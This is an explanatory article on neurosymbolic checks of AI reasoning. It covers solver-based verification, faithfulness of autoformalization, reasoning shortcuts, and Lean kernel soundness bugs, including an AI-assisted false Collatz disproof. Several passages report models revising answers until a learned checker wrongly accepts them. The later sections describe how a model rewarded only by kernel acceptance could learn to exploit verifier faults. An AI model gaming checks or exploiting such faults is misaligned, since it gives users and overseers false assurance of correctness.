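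The drawback is that VERGE combines proofs and votes in one score. A claim counts 1.0 if Z3 proves it, 0.9 if the panel supports it, 0.7 if it is possible but not proved, and 0 if it is contradicted. With m as the average and s as the standard deviation of these values, the score is

score = m × max(0.5, 1 − s / (m + 0.01))

VERGE accepts an answer if its claims are consistent with one another and it scores at least 0.75. An answer made up entirely of claims that the panel supports scores 0.9, so it passes without any proof. The claim in the refund answer is possible but not proved, so it counts 0.7. If the answer also contains three claims that Z3 can prove, such as that four hours is more than three, it scores about 0.8 and passes. The user would see an accepted answer that still depends on the unknown rebooking. Singh and colleagues warn that a label such as "verified" may create false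 confidence, and recommend marking proved claims separately from those that only have the panel's support.

### Revising an answer until it passes

Solvers can give a language model more precise feedback than "wrong, try again". If an answer contains contradictory claims, VERGE computes a minimal correction set, which is a set of claims whose removal makes the rest consistent, with no unnecessary removals. Suppose a rule denies refunds to everyone who accepted rebooking, and a reply states that the flight was four hours late, that the passenger accepted rebooking, and that a refund is due. Removing either the rebooking claim or the refund claim resolves the contradiction, but removing the delay claim does not. The solver can't determine which of the two conflicting claims is false, so the language model still has to choose what to change.

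Detailed feedback seems to matter. When Singh and colleagues told the model only that its claims were inconsistent, its score on the logic-grid puzzles fell from 91.0 to 72.5 per cent. In 2024, Stechly and colleagues found that detailed criticism gave GPT-4 little advantage on most of their tasks. Newer models may make better use of detail, or the difference may come from the tasks, since removing the detail lowered Singh and colleagues' score by only 2.5 points on questions from a law-school admission test.

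Singh and colleagues report VERGE's average gain in accuracy as 9.3 points in one part of the paper and 18.7 per cent in another. Some of the comparisons are doubtful. Without VERGE, GPT-OSS-120B scored 32.0 per cent on FOLIO, about what guessing among the three possible answers would give, so the baseline may not have been working properly. With VERGE, the model scored 84.7 per cent. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B scored 89.2 per cent with VERGE, although only about 30 per cent of its formulas were valid code. Singh and colleagues say the solver was acting merely as a spell-checker in that case. Much of the gain on FOLIO must therefore have come from something other than proofs, perhaps from more attempts.

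Revision can also make reasoning more likely to pass the check without improving the answers. When VeriCoT sent the problems it found back to the model, the share of reasoning that passed on logic problems rose from 45.2 to 60.1 per cent. But the share of right answers among those that passed fell from 94.1 to 90.1 per cent, and overall accuracy fell from 75.8 to 74.1 per cent. On tax law, the pass rate rose by ten points and accuracy by 1.4 points. The revised reasoning was easier to formalise, which may help a reader who wants to inspect it, but the answers were about as good as before.

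A strict symbolic check holds up better than a learned judge when a model keeps revising. An and colleagues allowed up to ten revisions of answers to 14 questions that the source documents could not answer. Automated Reasoning checks approved one of the 14. A check that required three language-model verdicts to agree approved nine, and a single language-model judge approved all 14. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the concern that a model revising its answer until it is approved will find one that a learned checker wrongly accepts. On real company policies, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 per cent. Most of the increase came from answers like the one about the refund, where the model could add a missing condition.

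For answers with more than 20 claims, one round of revision in VERGE takes 15 to 30 seconds. The process needs about six rounds on average, so a long answer could take two or three minutes. VERGE uses only simple kinds of logic in which the solver can always reach a result. It can't prove claims that need general statements about all objects, products of unknown quantities or recursive definitions, so the panel judges those instead.

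### Training a model to use the solver

Small models would reduce the computing power these checks need, but they often write formulas that the solver can't parse. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 4, 9 and 27 billion weights to use the Z3 solver as a scratchpad. The model writes a small logical program, runs it, reads the result, corrects the program if needed, and decides when to give its final answer.

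The training examples came from a teacher model that attempted each problem several times without seeing the answer. Ganguly and colleagues used an attempt as an example to imitate only if it reached the right answer and included a program that ran, represented the problem, and tested something nontrivial. Without these conditions, a model that had already guessed "refund" could write a program stating only that a refund is due and report that Z3 found it consistent. The models first learned to imitate the good attempts, then trained further on contrasts between those attempts and failed or poorly supported ones.

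Training raised the 4-billion-weight model's share of correct attempts from 85.6 to 97.0 per cent on 7,254 problems from 37 test collections. The share of problems it solved in all four of four attempts rose from 64.1 to 91.7 per cent. The second figure matters more to a user who will see only one attempt and wants it to be dependable. Training also reduced solver calls per attempt from 4.10 to 2.52, and tokens from about 19,000 to about 12,700.

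The improvement was much smaller for the model with 27 billion weights, which already gave the right answer in 99.1 per cent of attempts before training and did so in 99.5 per cent afterwards. Results were lower on problems kept out of training. The trained 4-billion-weight model solved 74.3 per cent of 180 such problems on every one of four attempts, up from 39.5 per cent before training. On five harder held-out collections, it solved 43.9 per cent.

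One comparison suggests that the models learned something about using the solver. A version that Ganguly and colleagues trained only on the final answers solved 12.6 per cent of the hard problems in all four attempts, while a version trained to imitate the complete attempts solved 40.9 per cent.

All these percentages count answers that match an answer key, whether or not the solver proved them. In the trained 4-billion-weight model's correct attempts, 36 per cent of solver calls found the inconsistency that a proof requires, and most of the others were consistency tests or failed programs. The 37 collections also include general-knowledge and medical questions, for which the solver can confirm that an answer follows from the facts in the program but not that those facts, which the model wrote, are true.

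### Building the rules into the output

A system can prevent the network from producing an answer that breaks a rule, instead of checking the answer once it is finished. The most widely used method is grammar-constrained decoding. Before each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a text that fits a given grammar and sets the probability of all the others to zero. The model then chooses from the rest. If the model finishes its output, the output is certain to fit the grammar. This method takes little computation and is reliable for producing valid computer code or a correctly filled form.

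A grammar gives much weaker assurance about content than about format. Suppose the airline's chatbot has to fill in two fields, "rebooked" and "refund", and the grammar forbids "yes" in both. A model with no information about whether the passenger accepted rebooking can still write "no" in the first field and "yes" in the second. The completed form obeys the rule but doesn't show that the information was missing. The designer could allow "unknown" as an entry, but the grammar cannot ensure that the model uses it when information is missing.

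Blocking tokens one at a time also distorts the model's preferences. Suppose a model begins its answer with A 90 per cent of the time and with B 10 per cent of the time. Only 1 per cent of its continuations after A satisfy the grammar, but all of those after B do. Among the model's unconstrained answers that fit the grammar, the share beginning with A is

0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 8 per cent

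The constrained model still begins with A 90 per cent of the time, because A alone does not break the constraint. It then has to continue with text that it would rarely have produced without the constraint.

A constraint layer enforces a rule in the last step of a network that outputs a fixed list of scores. To enforce "if A, then B", for example, the layer can replace the score for B with the larger of the scores for A and B. If the same threshold applies to both, the network can never accept A and reject B. Penalizing the network for breaking the rule during training does not guarantee this. Simple layers add almost no computation, but if the network is wrong about A, the layer may make it wrong about B as well. The method also requires a fixed set of outputs, so it does not apply directly to free text.

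DeepProbLog, a programming language from 2018, combines neural networks with logical rules by treating the networks' outputs as probabilities. A network might read a scanned form and give a probability of 0.2 that the passenger ticked the box for rebooking. If the delay was certainly over three hours, the refund rule then gives a probability of 0.8 that a refund is due. DeepProbLog guarantees that the 0.8 follows from the rules and the network's estimate, and the figure retains the uncertainty that a forced "yes" or "no" would hide. The result will still be wrong if the network misread the form. Exact calculation can also become very slow, because the number of combinations may grow exponentially with the number of uncertain facts.

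These methods need rules that a program can apply exactly. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) extends them to policies with vague clauses. In its system, Logitext, a person marks the clauses of a document and the logical connections between them, but a clause such as "the message expresses a violent intention" stays in ordinary language. To produce an example that fits the policy, the solver Z3 first chooses which clauses should be true and which false. A language model then writes a text to match, and another call to a language model judges whether each clause is true of the text. If the text still doesn't match after several revisions, Z3 rules out that combination and tries another.

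Z3 is particularly good at covering all the cases. Oh and colleagues asked models to list the combinations of clauses that would satisfy a content-moderation policy, a task useful for testing moderation systems. GPT-5 missed more than 99 per cent of the combinations that Z3 could list. The advantage was less consistent in simple classification, where the system only has to apply the policy to existing text. Logitext did better than ordinary prompting of GPT-4o on seven of the ten tasks with larger samples, but on a task about companies' supply-chain disclosures it scored 33 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for ordinary prompting. The logic connecting the clauses was exact, but the language model misjudged individual clauses, sometimes in cases where it had reached the right answer by reading the whole document.

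## Do the symbols mean what the checker assumes?

If a formula differs in meaning from the sentence it translates, a valid proof of the formula establishes the wrong claim. Logicians and linguists studied how sentences relate to formulas long before language models began translating one into the other, and their work helps explain where translation fails.

### Truth in a structure and truth in the world

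In the 1930s the Polish logician Alfred Tarski defined truth for sentences of formal languages. His definition states when the simplest formulas are true, then gives a rule for each way of combining them. For example, "A and B" is true when A is true and B is true. Around 1970 the American logician Richard Montague argued that the same method works for English. In his approach each word has a meaning and the grammar determines how meanings combine, so a finite dictionary gives truth conditions for an unlimited number of sentences.

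Truth in this sense is relative to a set of objects and a list of what each predicate applies to. Logicians call the two together a model or a structure, and "structure" avoids confusion with language models. For example, a structure might have two managers, Ana and Ben, and two payments, 1 and 2. If the list for "approved" contains only the pairs (Ana, 1) and (Ben, 2), then "Ana approved payment 1" is true in the structure and "Ana approved payment 2" is false. Two formulas are logically equivalent if they have the same truth value in every structure.

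When a solver proves a conclusion, the conclusion is true in every structure where the premises are true. It is guaranteed to be true of the real company only if the premises are true of the company and the predicates apply to the right things. Suppose somebody else used Ben's password to approve payment 2, so the payment log contains (Ben, 2). "Ben approved payment 2" is then true in the structure built from the log but false in the real company. The predicate's name doesn't prevent this error, because the solver would get the same result if the predicate were called P17.

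### One sentence, several formulas

The sentence "every manager approved one payment" has at least two readings. The managers may each have approved a different payment:

∀x (Manager(x) → ∃y (Payment(y) ∧ Approved(x, y)))

Or there may be a single payment that all of them approved:

∃y (Payment(y) ∧ ∀x (Manager(x) → Approved(x, y)))

The symbol ∃y means "there is a y such that". The formulas differ only in the order of "every" and "one", which linguists call a difference in scope. In the example of Ana and Ben above, the first formula is true and the second is false.

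Suppose the company releases a payment only after every manager has approved it, and a program uses a solver to check whether any payment qualifies. The solver proves that one does when given the second formula. When given the first, it finds the case of Ana and Ben and reports that the conclusion does not follow. Both results are correct for their formulas. But if the writer meant that each manager approved at least one payment, not necessarily the same one, a program that relied on the second formula could release money without the required approvals.

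"One" may also mean "exactly one", which adds further readings. Other ambiguities come from grammar, as in "every student saw a teacher with a telescope", where either the students or the teacher may have the telescope. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites an audit of translation datasets in which up to 48 per cent of the sentences had more than one legitimate reading.

Even after choosing the right scope, the translator has other decisions to make. "One large payment" needs a threshold, such as €10,000, which is more precise than anything the writer meant. Context determines whether "every manager" covers the whole company or only the finance department. A human reader would also assume that a withdrawn approval no longer counts, although the sentence doesn't mention withdrawals. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) acknowledges that some sentences have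 no single formal counterpart. It also lists more straightforward errors in language models' translations, such as writing a formula that fits only common cases or omitting part of the sentence.

Ambiguity also makes translation systems hard to compare. A test set with one reference formula per sentence counts other legitimate readings as errors, and some of the reference formulas are wrong. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, concludes that noise in the common test sets and the lack of a standard evaluation make it difficult to say which method is best.

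### Deriving the formulas from a grammar

Before language models, researchers followed Montague and used explicit grammars to translate sentences into logic. Johan Bos and Katja Markert entered a system of this kind in the 2005 Recognising Textual Entailment challenge, in which programs had to decide whether one short text follows from another. Their system translated both texts into logic and searched for a proof. It found proofs for fewer than 4 per cent of the 800 test pairs, and human annotators had judged that the second text did not follow in about a quarter of those pairs. Bos and Markert attributed the small number of proofs to missing background knowledge. VeriCoT uses a language model to supply premises of this kind.

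FOL-Proof uses a grammar to check a language model's translation of a sentence into logic, rather than to produce it. A hand-built grammar of English first analyses the sentence, and a fixed program turns each analysis into one or more formulas to cover the different possible scopes. The solver Z3 then tests whether the language model's formula is logically equivalent to any of them. If it is, FOL-Proof issues a certificate. If Z3 finds no match, FOL-Proof rejects the formula only if it has searched all the readings it can handle, and otherwise abstains.

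Clark and Katz tested this on correct translations and on copies with one deliberate error, such as a reversed implication. They compared it with small language models acting as judges and with round-trip translation. In round-trip translation, a language model turns the formula into English and back into logic, and the check passes if the two formulas are equivalent. They used the ProofWriter logic problems and LongFaithCheck, a set of longer sentences they built themselves.

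| Checker | ProofWriter: correct accepted | ProofWriter: faulty rejected | LongFaithCheck: correct accepted | LongFaithCheck: faulty rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights, as judge | 80.1% | 97.8% | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| Round-trip translation | 90.3% | 22.0% | 0.9% | 98.8% |

The scores are perfect only on sentences that the grammar can analyse. On the full set of correct ProofWriter translations, FOL-Proof accepted 77.8 per cent and abstained on the rest. Larger language models would probably also have judged the translations more accurately.

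FOL-Proof wrongly accepted ten of the 3,000 formulas that language models had written for LongFaithCheck, and made no other mistakes. Five were for sentences like "some manager approved every payment", where it certified the reading in which different managers may have approved different payments. In the other five, it accepted a formula meaning "no A is P" for "some A is not P", a reading the grammar permits but few speakers would intend. Clark and Katz argue that the first five are legitimate readings missing from the test set. That is a fair linguistic point, but a user needs the intended reading. FOL-Proof would certify either of the two formulas about managers and payments, although only one justifies releasing the money. It could not express "exactly one", because its logic has no sign for equality.

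The certificates made later reasoning more reliable. When a symbolic reasoner used only certified formulas, it correctly answered every question it attempted on three test sets. It attempted only 25.5, 56.7 and 70.2 per cent of the questions, because one uncertified premise blocks a whole problem. FOL-Proof also needs a set of interpretation rules for each kind of text. Clark and Katz wrote these rules with a language model's help and tested them partly on the benchmarks, so it is unknown how well FOL-Proof would handle ordinary prose.

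### Wrong formulas that pass the usual tests

A translation error may leave the solver's verdict unchanged. If the translator of the airline's refund rule writes "less than three hours" instead of "more than three hours", the solver still proves that a passenger who declined rebooking after a cancellation gets a refund. The mistake appears only when someone asks about a delay.

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*. Of the 950 language-model translations they collected, 260 ran correctly and gave the expected verdict but were not equivalent to a reference formula. Checking only the verdict cannot separate these from the good translations, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing, on a scale where 1 means that every good translation ranks above every bad one. A vote among five translations scored 0.863.

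Singh and colleagues then trained a language model with 27 billion weights to recognise the errors. Z3 compared each training example with its reference and labelled it equivalent or not, and the model learned to predict the label from the problem and the translation alone. It scored 0.961, and between 0.642 and 0.964 on other styles of logic problem.

The trained model predicts whether a translation agrees with the reference, but the reference may not match what the writer meant. On a set of disputed cases, the model scored 0.907 at predicting equivalence to the reference but 0.679 at predicting which translations a panel judged faithful to the original. A language model used as a judge scored higher on the second task, at 0.778. The panel consisted of language models, so even the faithfulness scores do not measure human intentions directly.

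Mathematics has the same problem. The extreme value theorem states, roughly, that a continuous function on a closed interval reaches a maximum, meaning that there is a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) give a faulty Lean version in which for every y there is a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x). This is the same change of scope as in the sentence about managers. The faulty version is trivially true, since x can be y itself, and Lean will accept a proof of it. In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19 per cent of one system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning.

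They test a formal statement by checking what it implies and what implies it. A language model generates related statements, called probes, from the original text and predicts how each should relate to a faithful translation. After a second translation step, Lean tries to prove these relations. For example, a translation that omits a condition might imply something about an empty set that the original theorem does not. The method detected 89.6 per cent of deliberately introduced errors while wrongly flagging 3 per cent of faithful translations. A language model acting as judge detected 63.3 per cent at the same false-alarm rate.

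Some errors escape nearly all the probes. A probe aimed at errors in the types of mathematical objects exposed such an error about 31 per cent of the time. If the probes were independent, eight of them would catch about 95 per cent of these errors, but the method caught 66 per cent. The strict limit on false alarms may explain part of the difference.

In one of Mohammad and Sheikh's examples, the translation turned a true theorem into a false one, although they treat the change as a difference of convention. The original theorem is that every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, meaning that it never sends two different elements to the same one. The translation replaced groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses. The theorem fails for monoids because, for example, strings of letters form a monoid and measuring their length is a homomorphism. Its kernel is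 trivial because only the empty string has length 0, yet "a" and "b" both have length 1. Every probe of the translation gave the expected result, though a separate comparison of types flagged the mismatch.

### Comparing a translation with a trusted one

If experts have already written a correct formal version, a program can check a new translation by trying to prove that the two imply each other. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) explains why this test is too weak in Lean. Lean's mathematical library contains proofs that 5 is prime and that the square root of 2 is irrational. Each statement therefore implies the other, because a proof can ignore its assumption and take the conclusion from the library. A stronger theorem prover makes the test worse, since it can do this for more pairs of unrelated statements. FOL-Proof avoids the problem by requiring the two statements to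 have the same truth value in every structure, including those where "prime" applies to a different set of numbers.

Li and colleagues accept two statements as equivalent only if a chain of permitted steps turns each into the other. A step may rearrange the logic, rewrite a phrase with an equation or "if and only if" theorem from the library, change a variable, or weaken the statement in one of a few fixed ways. No step may prove the conclusion from scratch. In its main test, an automatic search for such chains accepted 65.6 per cent of the equivalent pairs and none of the non-equivalent ones.

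A language model found more proofs, but with two of four prompts it also "proved" both directions for about two in five of the non-equivalent pairs. A separate program inspected which steps each proof used. It accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs and, with the best prompt, 81.1 per cent of the 407 equivalent ones. The method still needs a trusted reference, and a translation that copies a mistake in the reference will pass.

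Language models can judge translations without a reference, but their judgments can be inconsistent. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined ten pairs of Lean translations in which GPT-5.2 had accepted one and rejected the other. Lean proved the two statements equivalent in nine of the pairs. In one pair, the statements were identical word for word, but GPT-5.2 had graded one 10 and the other 2.

### Why agreement between translations is not faithfulness

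Most systems have no trusted reference, so the main remedy is to translate the same text several times and have a solver compare the results. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, for example, compare three translations. This works well against random errors, because two translations rarely omit the same clause by chance. It works badly when something in the sentence causes the same mistake in every translation.

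Suppose the writer of "every manager approved one payment" meant that each manager approved some payment, possibly a different one, but each of three translators independently has an 80 per cent chance of choosing the single-payment reading. All three will choose the wrong reading 0.8³ = 51.2 per cent of the time and the right one 0.2³ = 0.8 per cent of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong in more than 98 per cent of cases. Neither different models with the same preference nor a better solver would help, because the translators in this example are already independent and the solver already compares the formulas perfectly.

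Round-trip translation has a similar weakness. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a procedure that translates a text into logic, turns the formula back into ordinary language, translates that into logic again, and checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If the first translation uses the single-payment reading, an accurate English rendering is "there is one payment that every manager approved". This sentence is much less ambiguous, so the second translation will probably match the first. A wrong formula is therefore more likely to pass when the language model describes it accurately. That may be why the round-trip check rejected only 22 per cent of the faulty ProofWriter formulas in Clark and Katz's test.

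*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) reports that 135 of 144 software requirements passed a round-trip translation test, and all 144 passed after one round of repair. This shows that the translation is stable, but a repair that makes two formulas agree can't establish that either matches the original requirement.

Disagreement between translations is often more informative. If two formulas are not equivalent, the solver can produce a structure in which one is true and the other false, such as the one with Ana and Ben. A program could describe this case to the writer and ask whether the sentence is true of it. The answer would settle the scope without requiring the writer to read logic. Clark and Katz mention a system, CLOVER, that finds such cases but uses a language model to choose between the formulas, so the result again depends on whichever reading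 the model tends to favor.

Small error rates also add up over a long argument. If each of 20 steps has a 99 per cent chance of a faithful translation, and the chances are independent, the probability that all 20 are faithful is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

For the whole argument to reach 99 per cent, each step would need a probability of about 99.95 per cent. Real errors are seldom independent. If they tended to fall in the same arguments, the figure for the whole argument could be as high as 99 per cent, and if no argument contained more than one, it would be 80 per cent. An unfaithful step doesn't always make the final answer wrong, but a proof that relies on one no longer supports the answer.

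### Networks that attach the wrong meaning to a symbol

In many neurosymbolic systems, the symbols come from images rather than sentences. For example, a network processes an image from a car's camera and outputs whether it contains a pedestrian or a red light. A symbolic program then applies the rule that the car must stop if either is present. *Symbol grounding* is the task of connecting such symbols to the right things in the world. Naming a symbol "pedestrian" in the rule does not ground it, because the network learns from its training examples when to output that symbol.

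Those examples usually give only the correct action, "stop" or "go". In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), Marconato, Vergari and colleagues show that a network trained this way can satisfy the rule perfectly while reporting every pedestrian as a red light. The car stops at the right times, so nothing in training corrects the mistake. They call this a *reasoning shortcut*, meaning a solution that fits the training data as well as possible but gives the concepts the wrong meanings. More examples of the same kind do not help, because the right and wrong solutions predict the same action in every picture.

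The error becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network. Suppose it is installed in an ambulance with a new rule that allows driving through red lights in an emergency. The ambulance will then drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. A formal proof would not reveal the fault. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a verifier may try to prove that a car always stops for pedestrians, using a trained network to define "pedestrian". If the network's concept is wrong, the proof does not show that the car stops for actual pedestrians.

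Marconato and colleagues' 2023 paper gives a way to count the shortcuts. Let g be the true situation, α(g) the situation the network outputs, and β the rule that turns a situation into an action. The network fits the data if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every situation in training. Two concepts, pedestrian and red light, give four situations: neither, pedestrian only, red light only, and both. Only "neither" means "go", so the network must output it correctly. It can output any of the other three situations for each of those three, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 solutions, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts.

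The main mitigations work by ruling out some of these solutions. Multi-task learning trains the same network on several rules. The ambulance's emergency rule, for example, makes the action depend on pedestrians alone, so a network trained on both rules can no longer confuse a pedestrian with a red light when only one is present. Reconstruction requires the reported concepts to retain enough information to rebuild the input, which forces different situations to get different reports. Concept supervision adds direct labels for pedestrians and red lights. Applied to the two-concept example, the counting method gives:

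| Training requirement | Solutions that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "stop" or "go" only | 27 | 26 |
| Reconstruction as well | 6 | 5 |
| Emergency rule as well | 4 | 3 |
| Reconstruction and emergency rule | 2 | 1 |
| Full labels for both concepts | 1 | 0 |

With reconstruction alone, a model can still completely swap pedestrians and red lights. Full labels remove every shortcut in this example, but learning from a rule is attractive partly because it avoids the work of producing them.

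Restricting the network's design can also help. If a system must add two handwritten digits and uses the same recogniser for both, the sum of two equal digits determines what they are, since two equal digits that add up to 6 must both be 3. The restriction doesn't help if the rule tests whether two binary digits differ, because swapping 0 and 1 throughout leaves every answer unchanged.

Adding logical rules without enough other examples can create a different shortcut. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) notes that a network can satisfy "if P, then Q" by always reporting that P is false. For example, a car's network could obey "if there is a pedestrian, stop" by never reporting a pedestrian.

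In 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues found shortcuts even with large, unbiased training sets, and none of the remedies they tested worked in every case. The later survey describes methods that make a network's predictions less certain when the training data don't settle a concept's meaning, for instance by training several networks and comparing their concepts. But it lists how to reduce shortcuts effectively without costly labels as an open problem. The shortcuts may do no harm in a system that only has to choose the right action under a fixed rule. A developer who wants to reuse the concepts, explain decisions with them or prove theorems about them has to test the concepts themselves against labelled examples.

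## What does a machine-checked proof settle, and who checks the checker?

When a formal statement has the intended meaning, a proof assistant can check a proof of it without anyone following the argument. In 2026 language models began to produce formal proofs of famous open problems, some of them too long for any person to read. Trust in these results depends on a few small checking programs, and in July 2026 two of them accepted a false proof.

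### How a kernel checks a proof

The following is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem refund_due (Cancelled Refund : Prop)
    (c : Cancelled) (rule : Cancelled → Refund) : Refund :=
  rule c
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces two statements, which stand for "the airline cancelled the flight" and "a refund is due". The second line lists the assumptions, c (a proof that the airline cancelled) and rule (a proof that a cancellation implies a refund), followed by the conclusion, Refund. The third line is the proof. In Lean, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so "rule c" applies that function to c to give a proof of Refund.

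Lean's kernel checks this by working out what each expression proves. Here, `rule` proves `Cancelled → Refund` and `c` proves `Cancelled`. The part before the arrow matches what `c` proves, so `rule c` proves `Refund`. This is the stated conclusion, so the kernel accepts the proof. If a language model had proposed `c rule` instead, the kernel would have rejected it because `c` is not a function. Longer proofs need further rules for definitions, equations and induction, which the kernel applies just as mechanically.

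People and models rarely write proofs in this basic form. They write short commands, called tactics, and a part of Lean much larger than the kernel turns them into a full proof for the kernel to check. As long as the theorem's statement reaches the kernel unchanged, a mistake by the model or in a tactic can only make the proof fail.

An accepted theorem follows from Lean's axioms if the kernel and the computer work correctly. The Lean manual describes three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians use freely. A Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. An author could "prove" the Riemann Hypothesis in one line by adding it as an axiom, but the list would show this. The list also shows whether the proof has a gap, which Lean's users mark with the word "sorry".

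### From olympiad problems to unsolved ones

Developers can also train a model on proofs that the kernel accepts. Google DeepMind did this with AlphaProof, which it announced in July 2024. A language model translated about a million mathematics problems into Lean, and AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof of each one, then learned from those that Lean accepted. Many of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, bringing DeepMind's total to 28 points, one below a gold medal. People had translated the contest problems by hand, and some of the proofs took days to find.

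Two years later, models were writing far larger formal proofs. In early September 2026 Anthropic announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof takes 13 million lines, according to *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, an article by the software-security company Trail of Bits. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a five-year project to formalise the theorem, and that AI did the work in 11 days. Mathematicians had accepted Andrew Wiles's proof since the 1990s, so the formal proof did not change the theorem's standing. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity from the following week, says the announcement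 attracted little attention.

OpenAI's claim of 8 September concerned a still-open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, offers $1 million for solving each one. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth outside force, speeds up without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the argument about 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version.

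De Moura says that members of the Lean community ran the proof through checkers they had built, and that it passed. Some mathematicians still dispute whether it answers the original question. The official problem has four versions, and OpenAI's proof settles the two that allow an outside force, so it does not show that a fluid can break down without one. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

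On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the Lean code does not correspond to the written proof in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The kernel checked only the Lean version, so if a reader finds a gap in the paper, the Lean proof may not fill it.

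On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can break down with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported soon afterwards that the proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released. *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, also in Hindustan Times, noted that nobody outside the team had yet checked the claim.

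For a third Millennium problem, people judged whether the formal statement was right and relied on Lean's kernel to check the proof. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, exists in a rigorous sense. This is half of the official problem, and the other half, about the masses of particles, remains open. A committee of five outside physicists examined the Lean version, about a million lines long, to confirm that it addressed the right problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they declared themselves satisfied on 10 November but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

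### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

According to the Collatz conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean that he had produced with AI assistance. It had no marked gaps. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

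The disproof relied on a fault in Lean's kernel and did not contain a number that fails to reach 1. Reviewers, including Claude, could see that the proof was illegitimate. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, the statement that is never true. Every statement follows from False in Lean's logic, so someone could also have used the same fault to "prove" the conjecture.

The forum user skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean developers' account of what went wrong. Lean users can define new kinds of object in terms of themselves, such as a tree made of smaller trees. For one complicated form of these definitions, the kernel failed to check part of the definition. Nanoda checked that part, but because of an unrelated fault it didn't verify a name in another kind of expression. The disproof used both faults. The Lean developers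 classify the kernel fault as a programming mistake that left Lean's underlying logic intact.

They had a fix ready within an hour of Gopinathan's report, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day. Jeremy Chen had already reported the fault in nanoda, and it had been fixed a week earlier. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that his model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that the two faults were discovered so close together because models had recently become good enough to find them.

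Researchers using AI have found other faults in Lean. While testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer, Trail of Bits discovered that a function for cutting pieces out of text gave one result by its logical definition and another when compiled. Lean lets a proof use compiled code to speed up long calculations. By calculating the same thing both ways, Trail of Bits could derive a contradiction and, from that, Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. As with the Java program that multiplies incorrectly, the notation and the machine disagreed. The fault was outside the kernel, and the proof's list of axioms showed that it relied on compiled code, which requires an additional axiom. OpenAI has also reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers. It is unclear whether its staff were looking for them or found some because a model was exploiting them during training.

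That second possibility is serious for systems trained like AlphaProof. If the reward depends only on whether the kernel accepts a proof, a model that happens to find a fault gets the same reward as one that finds a real proof, and further training will make it use the fault more often.

Kernels have had faults before. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that an average of one critical bug a year had been found in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. In contrast, *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version of Lean, during its release history. But people mostly wrote proofs in good faith in those years, so that record is weak evidence of how the software stands up to models that try millions of unusual inputs.

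### Isolation and independent kernels

A Lean file is also a program that can run other code when Lean loads it. A hostile file could change what the notation means or interfere with the software that reports the result. Lean's users have known this for years. In an online discussion between Hernández and Rute (2025), Violeta Hernández recalled that when someone proposed recording verified Lean proofs on a blockchain, the community immediately thought of many ways to cheat.

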